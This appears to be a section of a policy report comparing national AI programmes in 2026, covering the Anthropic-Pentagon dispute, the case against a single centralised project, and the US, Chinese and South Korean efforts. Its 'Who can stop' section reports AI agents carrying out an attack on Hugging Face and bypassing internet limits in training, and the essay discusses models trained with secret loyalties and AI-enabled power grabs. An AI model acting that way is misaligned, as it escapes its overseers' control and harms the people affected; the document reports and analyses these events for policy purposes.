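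In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

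On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

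At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the defence department and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

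The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. Losing the contract would have put little pressure on the company, which may help explain why the department threatened to do much more than cancel it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

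The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders. Wilfully refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act also protects a company from claims for damages if obeying makes it break a contract with another customer. Other parts of the Act let the government lend money, promise to buy goods and demand information from industry. President Biden used this last power in 2023 to require developers to report very large training runs. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in 2025.

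The Act has limits that matter for AI. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The government can no longer seize property under the Act, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

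Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no judge had to decide whether he could. Anthropic might have argued that the government had to accept its usage policy as a regular term of sale. The government might have replied that Anthropic already gave the defence department a looser policy than it gave other customers, so its terms were not fixed. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model is arguably a product the company does not supply. It might also have violated the company's freedom of speech.

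A government planning a national AI programme should therefore treat the Act as a good way to get its orders for chips or transformers filled first, but a much less certain way to take over a developer or dictate how a model behaves. The Act is also poorly suited to stopping work, because Congress wrote it to get things made.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

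| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
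| Procedures the department skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier but could not punish Anthropic for speaking out (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court in Washington held that the other law covers any supplier whose product might fail the department, whatever the supplier's motives. It did not say Lin was wrong about the statute she had ruled on. The court accepted that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and a report that Anthropic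 had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had given little weight to what seem to be the same incidents. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

The courts also disagreed about how much technical control Anthropic had. Lin found that the company could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both were partly right. A customer can keep using a delivered model after a quarrel, but AI is improving so quickly that the model will soon be out of date, and only the developer can supply the next version.

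The case was still open in late November 2026. The California ruling blocks the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, but the department can still exclude the company from its own contracts. The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

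The government has a good argument that no commander could rely on calling a company for permission during a battle. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the department called them for permission at the time. But the department could have avoided the problem by buying from another company. The designation may also make developers less willing to set any limits. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might get it designated.

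Buying elsewhere may not have removed the limits. OpenAI says its own defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of such clauses matters a great deal, and Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

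A government can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing with the developer on permitted uses before it depends on the model. The contract should also specify who settles disputes over use and how long the developer must keep supplying the model after the relationship ends. The government's threat to leave works only if it can carry it out, so it should keep a second developer under contract and test every few months whether its main tasks run on that developer's model.

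### Why one project concentrates power

If the department had built Claude in its own laboratory, there would have been no contract for a company to refuse. That would have suited Hegseth, but this kind of concentrated power is the main reason Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson oppose a single project in their note for Forethought. They think centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They give three reasons why it would concentrate power.

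Their first reason is that a single project would have no domestic rivals. It would control more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect abuse and a motive to expose it. They worry especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. An independent developer with similar models would have a better chance of noticing this.

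The Anthropic case gives this some support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, although their employers compete with it. Under a single project, they would all have worked for the government they were criticising. However, rivals' warnings about one another are unreliable, because rivals also gain from making one another look bad.

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a single project would leave everyone else with less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and cheaply, while a single project could keep its best model for itself without losing business. They expect this to weaken the rest of society, because very capable AI could help people do far more than today's chatbots can. Of their claims, this one seems the most likely to hold for a secret project and the least likely to hold for a project with a legal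 duty to sell.

They also expect a single project to have closer ties to the executive, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain the government's other resources, and the project and the executive would become less independent of each other. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the president, publish its reasons and sue, whereas the head of a government laboratory who refused could lose the job. Anthropic's independence didn't fully protect it, though, since the government still threatened it with billions of dollars in losses.

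From these claims Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps permanently. The conclusion depends on how capable the models become. A monopoly might let a group overthrow a government if its systems could replace most officials and soldiers, because a coup would no longer need those people to cooperate. A monopoly on today's models would be valuable but hardly enough for that.

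### Whether good design can answer the argument

Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could limit its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside checks, letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and legal limits on the project earning money, investing in media companies and lobbying politicians.

They doubt that such rules would constrain a single project as firmly as competition constrains a company. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to a competitor, and nobody has to enforce this from day to day. A rule that a single project must share its models lasts only as long as powerful people support it, because the project's political leaders can change or ignore it.

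This is a strong objection, but it overstates how durable competition is. Companies can merge, and one may pull so far ahead that the others no longer restrain it, so competition also depends on policy. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making a runaway leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, the rivals would be about 17 months behind. But the government would have to enforce that rule too, against a very powerful company.

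A fair comparison must therefore allow that a government might fail to enforce the rules for either arrangement. Having several developers still has an advantage, because some of them may resist if the rules fail, whereas in a single project only its own staff would be left to object.

### The scientists who objected in 1945

A committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, did object. In a report finished on 11 June 1945, they warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to control the weapons by treaty. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

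Franck took the report to Washington for Stimson, the secretary of war, but could not see him and had to leave it. The Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning ten days before the scientists finished the report. On 16 June the committee's four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed the version of 17 July. Oppenheimer did not allow it to circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office five days before the Army bombed Hiroshima. Truman was in Europe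 and almost certainly never saw it.

The scientists did not all agree. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, although it was unclear whether that meant destroying a city. Most of the rest preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. A staff vote might therefore not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

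The scientists had so little say because the government owned the bombs and the objections were secret. They could not publish their report, and the Army had classified the petition. Contracts would have made little difference, since DuPont and the universities worked under contract and had no say over the bombs either. Anthropic had more influence in 2026 because it owned its model and could argue in public. Staff at a secret AI project would be in much the same position as Szilard.

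Builders have no better right than an elected president to decide how a country fights, and Hegseth had a point when he objected to unelected executives deciding it. A programme can still make sure that the builders' views arrive in time to be considered. It could require the project's head to send any petition signed by, say, 50 staff to the president and a few cleared legislators within three days. Under that rule, Groves would have had to deliver Szilard's petition by about 22 July.

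### Who can stop

In the summer of 2026 private developers showed that they could halt some of their own work. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

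On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. The company ended that training run and paused all other training and all tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

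These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were still selling theirs. But it acted only after its agents had broken out of their limits, and its summer pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. It said it would resume the September work once it was confident in its new safeguards, and no outsider had the power to overrule it.

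In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later it paused some work anyway. A voluntary policy, strict or loose, is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do. The change does confirm that competition affects the decision to stop, at least when the pause would be long enough to lose a lead.

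The head of a single project could stop everything with one order, but might be unwilling to give it if the government had founded the project to win a race. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, yet continued at full speed after investigators in Strasbourg found documents in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because the original reason for the work was gone, but hardly anyone followed him. The country was still at war with Japan, so the bomb had another possible use. An AI project that found its rival far behind would also have other uses for its models, which would give it a reason to continue.

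The government can cancel the contracts in a contractor programme, but private AI training could continue. To halt that too, it needs a law that covers every developer above a certain size. Some companies may accept such a law. In October 2026, OpenAI told California's governor that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The next month, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that technical kill switches were redundant.

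Under either model, the founding law or contract should name several people who can each order a stop, and require more agreement to restart than to stop. It should also list the evidence needed for a restart, because managers under pressure will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever evidence they have. The programme can test the arrangement with an unannounced drill, in which inspectors order a halt on an ordinary working day and record how long every training run and agent takes to stop, including any that managers had forgotten were running.

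## Judging the programmes that exist in 2026

By November 2026 the United States, China and South Korea all had national AI programmes. American officials compared theirs to the Manhattan Project, and people involved in a secret Chinese effort reportedly did the same. The comparison is of little use unless we also ask who decides, who does the work and owns the result, who may know about it, and who may check or stop it.

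### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared its scale to Apollo's.

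The mission is meant to speed up science with AI, and the order does not mention AGI. The order requires the Department of Energy to build a shared platform from its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses.

The energy secretary sets priorities within his department, and Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, directs the mission. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies, which take part within their existing responsibilities and budgets. Gil therefore has far less authority than Leslie Groves had over the atomic bomb project. He can direct work at the Energy Department's laboratories, but he can't order another agency to hand over a computer or tell Google which models to train.

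The mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). That would take growth of about 7% a year. Gil says the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, so success would be like getting another $1 trillion worth of research every year at no extra cost. But there is no agreed measure of research productivity. The number of published papers could double without any increase in useful discoveries, especially if AI writes them.

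Gil and two laboratory directors declined to judge the mission by any single achievement, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That is reasonable for a programme with many aims, but it leaves outsiders without a clear test of success. The mission's goal depends on thousands of scientists changing how they work, which favours a contractor programme over a single project.

The order does set some goals that outsiders can check. The secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days (by 21 August 2026).

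### Companies that contribute instead of selling

On 18 December 2025 the Energy Department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such memorandums normally record an intention to work together without committing anyone to pay. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), anything the partners make for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean that it does not depend on one company's chips.

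In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up a consortium to bring the partners together. The non-profit institute RTI International runs it through an office called TechWerx. The consortium finds partners for projects, publicises funding and hosts working groups on models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). The members drive the working groups, and the consortium has much less power over them than NASA had over Apollo's contractors.

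The department then invited research teams to apply for $293 million and received more than 5,000 proposals. On 22 July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) counts 157 companies among the 342 participating institutions. Companies make up 46% of the participants but lead only 7% of the projects.

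The largest project would spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the Department of Energy could still cancel during negotiations. On 8 October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. One went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects.

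Unusually, technology companies are contributing resources to the mission instead of competing to sell them. On the day of the July awards, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members, including computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion by November, more than eight times the $293 million on offer to research teams. By contrast, the government repaid DuPont's costs for its work on the atomic bomb, although the company took a fee of only one dollar.

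The companies probably expect to benefit. Scientists who learn to work with one company's model may pay for it once the free credits run out, and the companies may also want the government's goodwill. The $2.5 billion is small for the industry, little more than one day of the capital spending that five large technology companies plan for 2026.

The figure is also hard to interpret, because a company can value its credits at the price it charges customers. If a credit that sells for $1 costs 40 cents to supply, $2.5 billion of credits would cost the companies $1 billion. An outsider would learn more from a list of how many computing hours each company had promised, on which chips and by what date.

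Free contributions also give the government less leverage, because a central staff can't withhold payment from a donor that delivers late, as it can from a contractor. Laboratories also can't count on a donated model staying available. Ten weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Each project should therefore be able to switch to another developer's model, just as the rule on chips should let it switch hardware.

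The order told the secretary to write policies on who owns inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. MeriTalk, which helped host a recent event with Gil, reports that teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. This resembles the second patent clause that the Office of Scientific Research and Development offered companies in the Second World War. The government will get better data and laboratories, but the most capable general models its scientists use will still belong to the developers.

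### Congress, oversight and the first results

The mission's goals, partners and awards are public, but the order requires vetting of the platform's outside users and protection of classified data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, takes part through its laboratories, so some of the work is presumably secret.

The energy secretary must report to the president every year on six subjects, including the platform's condition, research results and partnerships, but accidents and security breaches are not among them. This is a serious gap in a programme that gives outside researchers and AI agents access to government computers, particularly after the Medicare breach in Australia. The order also does not require the secretary to send the report to Congress or publish it. Adding accidents and breaches as a seventh subject and producing a public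 version would take very little work.

Congress has more control over the mission than any other outside body because the order provided no funding. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November, Congress had not yet agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on a temporary budget due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting the mission.

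About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. An executive order can't create this money, so it has to come from budgets that Congress approves. Some may be new money and some may be existing research under a new name. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Congress could settle this by asking each agency which projects it would have funded anyway and which it cut.

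The department unveiled the platform during the first year, and its teams have prepared hundreds of scientific datasets for use with AI. In October it published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. For example, a researcher can use it to have a coding assistant check a program for safety problems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

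The clearest reported gain comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Researchers there connected Frontier, one of the government's supercomputers, to Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates variations of existing code. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said the system had shortened some work from months, or potentially years, to days. This is one scientist's estimate, and experts still have to test the code before anyone can use it.

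The mission has mainly produced tools so far. This doesn't mean it has failed, because the department only chose its first projects in July. In 2027 the department could give similar teams the same problem, let only some of them use the platform, and compare how long each team takes to reach a correct answer. A few dozen such trials would measure productivity better than counting projects or partners.

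### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one did in law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast used "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans, so a new "super intelligence" office is not evidence that the government is building such a system.

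The same day, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of the companies' models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, signing was voluntary and the accord appears to have no legal force.

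Reuters reported that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law later (relayed by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh in *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*). The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, the vice president said at the time (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). For now, a company that broke the accord might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

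Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after his meeting with the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Press accounts of its charter name three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence official who had negotiated with Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members.

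The Force is a committee, although its name suggests a military command. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump's announcement gave it no specific powers and no role in enforcing the accord, and the White House has published no budget for it. Nine days after the announcement, the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* promoted the Genesis Mission and a schools competition but did not mention the Force.

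The Force must send the president a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites press reports that the group will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a requirement would be the Force's most useful result, because OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a voluntary accord gives companies no firm deadline for reporting the next one.

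The Justice Department has since created its own task force. Under a memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November, it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It has absorbed an earlier AI task force and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). These arrangements centralise law enforcement but don't put anyone in charge of AI development.

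Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. After the November elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies. Congressional committees can compel witnesses to testify, so they may provide stronger outside oversight than the accord.

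An executive order from June 2026 may matter more in the long run than the Force. It would let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. It also provides for classified tests of models, according to an unreviewed summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The preview gives the government a form of oversight, because officials can warn banks or power companies about a dangerous ability. It would give the government control if developers needed its permission to release a model.

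### China

China's leaders call their approach to important technologies a "new-type whole-nation system". The older whole-nation system produced China's atomic bomb in 1964 and its first satellite in 1970, when the state owned the factories and assigned people to jobs. In the new version, the state still chooses the priorities and helps pay, but it also relies on private companies and markets. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for using this system to develop AI.

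China's Communist Party sets the overall direction, and since 2023 a Central Science and Technology Commission has coordinated the main research priorities. But the country has no single laboratory for frontier AI. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete, train their own models and publish many of the weights. The state influences them through money, rules and purchasing. For example, before offering a chatbot to the public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

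China's published goals for AI models are mostly about using them. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A single secret laboratory would be a poor way to reach those targets, because factories, hospitals and shops have to buy the products and change how they work.

China treats chips differently from AI models. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and several other technologies. AI models were not on that list and came under a separate policy on spreading their use. China already has several strong model developers, but American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet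 machines that print the finest circuits.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret effort to build such a machine had produced a working prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had helped copy the technology, and some recruits worked under false names. Managers kept teams apart, and some staff slept on site during the working week. Huawei coordinated a network of firms and state institutes involving thousands of engineers, and the party's science commission supervised the effort. People who knew about the work compared it to the Manhattan Project.

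If the report is accurate, this is the closest of the 2026 programmes to a single project. Its goal also suits that structure much better than AGI does. Success has a clear test, which is whether the machine prints working chips. Specialist teams can work on separate parts, and a few chip factories would use the result. The engineers know that such a machine is possible because ASML sells one, much as the Soviet bomb-makers knew that the American bomb had worked.

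The prototype could generate the ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, although Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its machines did not make chips for sale until 2019, partly because it had to develop mirrors and light sources that nobody had made before. China can copy some of that work, but it still needs suppliers that can make equally precise parts. Reuters' account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and Chinese officials have not confirmed it, so a planner should give it less weight than a published budget.

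### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry is running a contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt for particular uses. In August 2025 it chose five teams from 15 applicants. The internet company Naver, the telephone company SK Telecom, the electronics group LG, the games company NC and the start-up Upstage each led a team, with other firms and universities as partners. The programme's budget was about 530 billion won (about $390 million), more than the $293 million that the much larger United States offered in its Genesis call.

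The ministry provides computing chips, data and help with hiring. The teams keep their own management, design and train their models, and make them available to others. The government planned to judge the teams about every six months and cut their number to two by 2027. The teams were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models from abroad.

This target is much clearer than AGI, but it can mislead when the best models approach a perfect score. If the best foreign model gets 98% of the answers right, a Korean model needs about 93% to meet the target, but would make three and a half times as many mistakes (7 in every 100 answers, against 2). The ministry should therefore compare mistakes as well as scores and keep adding harder tests.

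The first round ended in January 2026. Scores on standard tests counted for 40 points, experts' judgements for 35 and users' judgements for 25. LG came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also went through. The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but dropped both NC and Naver. NC had the lowest score, and the ministry ruled that Naver's model was not sufficiently independent because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model to process images.

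Naver argued that using an existing component was a technical choice and that the core of its model was its own. The ministry had good reason to care, because the contest is meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI. But engineers routinely build on published models, so the rules should have listed the parts each team had to make itself before training began. Without such a list, a team can spend months on a model that the judges then reject for a reason the team did not foresee.

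With two teams gone, the ministry reopened one place. Naver and NC chose not to compete for it, and the small company Motif Technologies won it in February. That brought the contest back to four teams for a second round, which the ministry planned to judge around August 2026. Adding Motif kept another approach in the contest, which helps if its methods differ from the others'.

The ministry can remove a team from the contest and stop giving it chips, as it did with Naver, but the team can carry on with its own money. Since the results of each round are public, voters and rival firms can judge the ministry's choices too. South Korea could lose this advantage if it ended up backing only one winner and left that company without a serious domestic competitor.

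### How to recognise a move towards a single project

No public evidence shows that any of the three countries has put its frontier AI developers under one command. A small secret laboratory could still exist, because governments can hide a few hundred people. A project that trained the largest models would be harder to hide, partly because other buyers would notice the shortage of chips.

New committees and speeches about the Manhattan Project are weak evidence of a change. Control over computing would be much stronger evidence. If the American government used the Defense Production Act to tell cloud companies which developer gets their chips, one official would be making decisions now left to the market. In China the equivalent would be an order to Alibaba and its rivals to pool their chips for one model.

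Spending on a single wartime-style project would show up in the budget. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak would take $122 billion a year, and the Senate committee's ceiling for Genesis is less than 0.4% of that. Congress could hide part of a large sum, as it did in 1944, but probably not all of it. However, a government could spend less by taking over equipment that companies had already bought, so a small budget does not rule out a single project.

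It would be stronger evidence of a secret project if researchers from rival companies started working at the same guarded site, or if a developer had to give its model weights to the state and stop selling its best model. Travel restrictions on researchers are a weaker sign. Press reports in 2025 said that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports, but a company might do that to protect trade secrets. A lack of published research is also weaker evidence than it was in 1942, when the absence of American papers on uranium alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, because many AI companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

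The report due in February 2027 will give an early indication of whether the United States is moving towards a single project. If it recommends that companies must report security breaches, oversight would be stronger and the developers would remain independent. If it recommends that the government approve each large training run, the government would gain a veto, though several companies could still compete. Only a plan for the government to choose which company trains the next model, and with whose chips, would come close to a single project.

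The table compares the programmes using the latest public accounts. It lists China's chip-making machine separately from its AI models because the state appears to organise them very differently.

| Programme | Who decides | Who does the work and owns the result | Who may know | Who may check or stop it | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | The Energy Department, with the president's science adviser coordinating other agencies | Universities, national laboratories and firms. Teams typically keep inventions, and developers keep their models | Goals and awards public, some data restricted | Congress through the budget, and the department project by project | Contractor programme with donated resources |
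| US Super Intelligence Force and accord | Clayton's group advises, the president decides and the companies run their own models | Officials write a report, and companies carry out the accord and keep their models | Members and accord public, few details of powers | Companies can ignore the accord without legal penalty, and Congress can investigate | Neither: a committee and a voluntary promise |
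| China's AI models | The party sets priorities, and companies choose their own models and methods | Competing companies, which own their models and publish many of them | Broad policy public, many company methods secret | The party and regulators, with no independent body able to overrule them | State-directed competition |
| China's chip-making machine, as Reuters reported it | The party's science commission, with Huawei coordinating | Firms and state institutes. Ownership undisclosed | Secret, with teams kept apart | The party leadership | Single project, but for equipment |
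| South Korea's model contest | The science ministry | Teams led by companies, which make their models available to others | Rules and results public | The ministry can remove a team, and parliament controls the budget | Contractor programme with eliminations |
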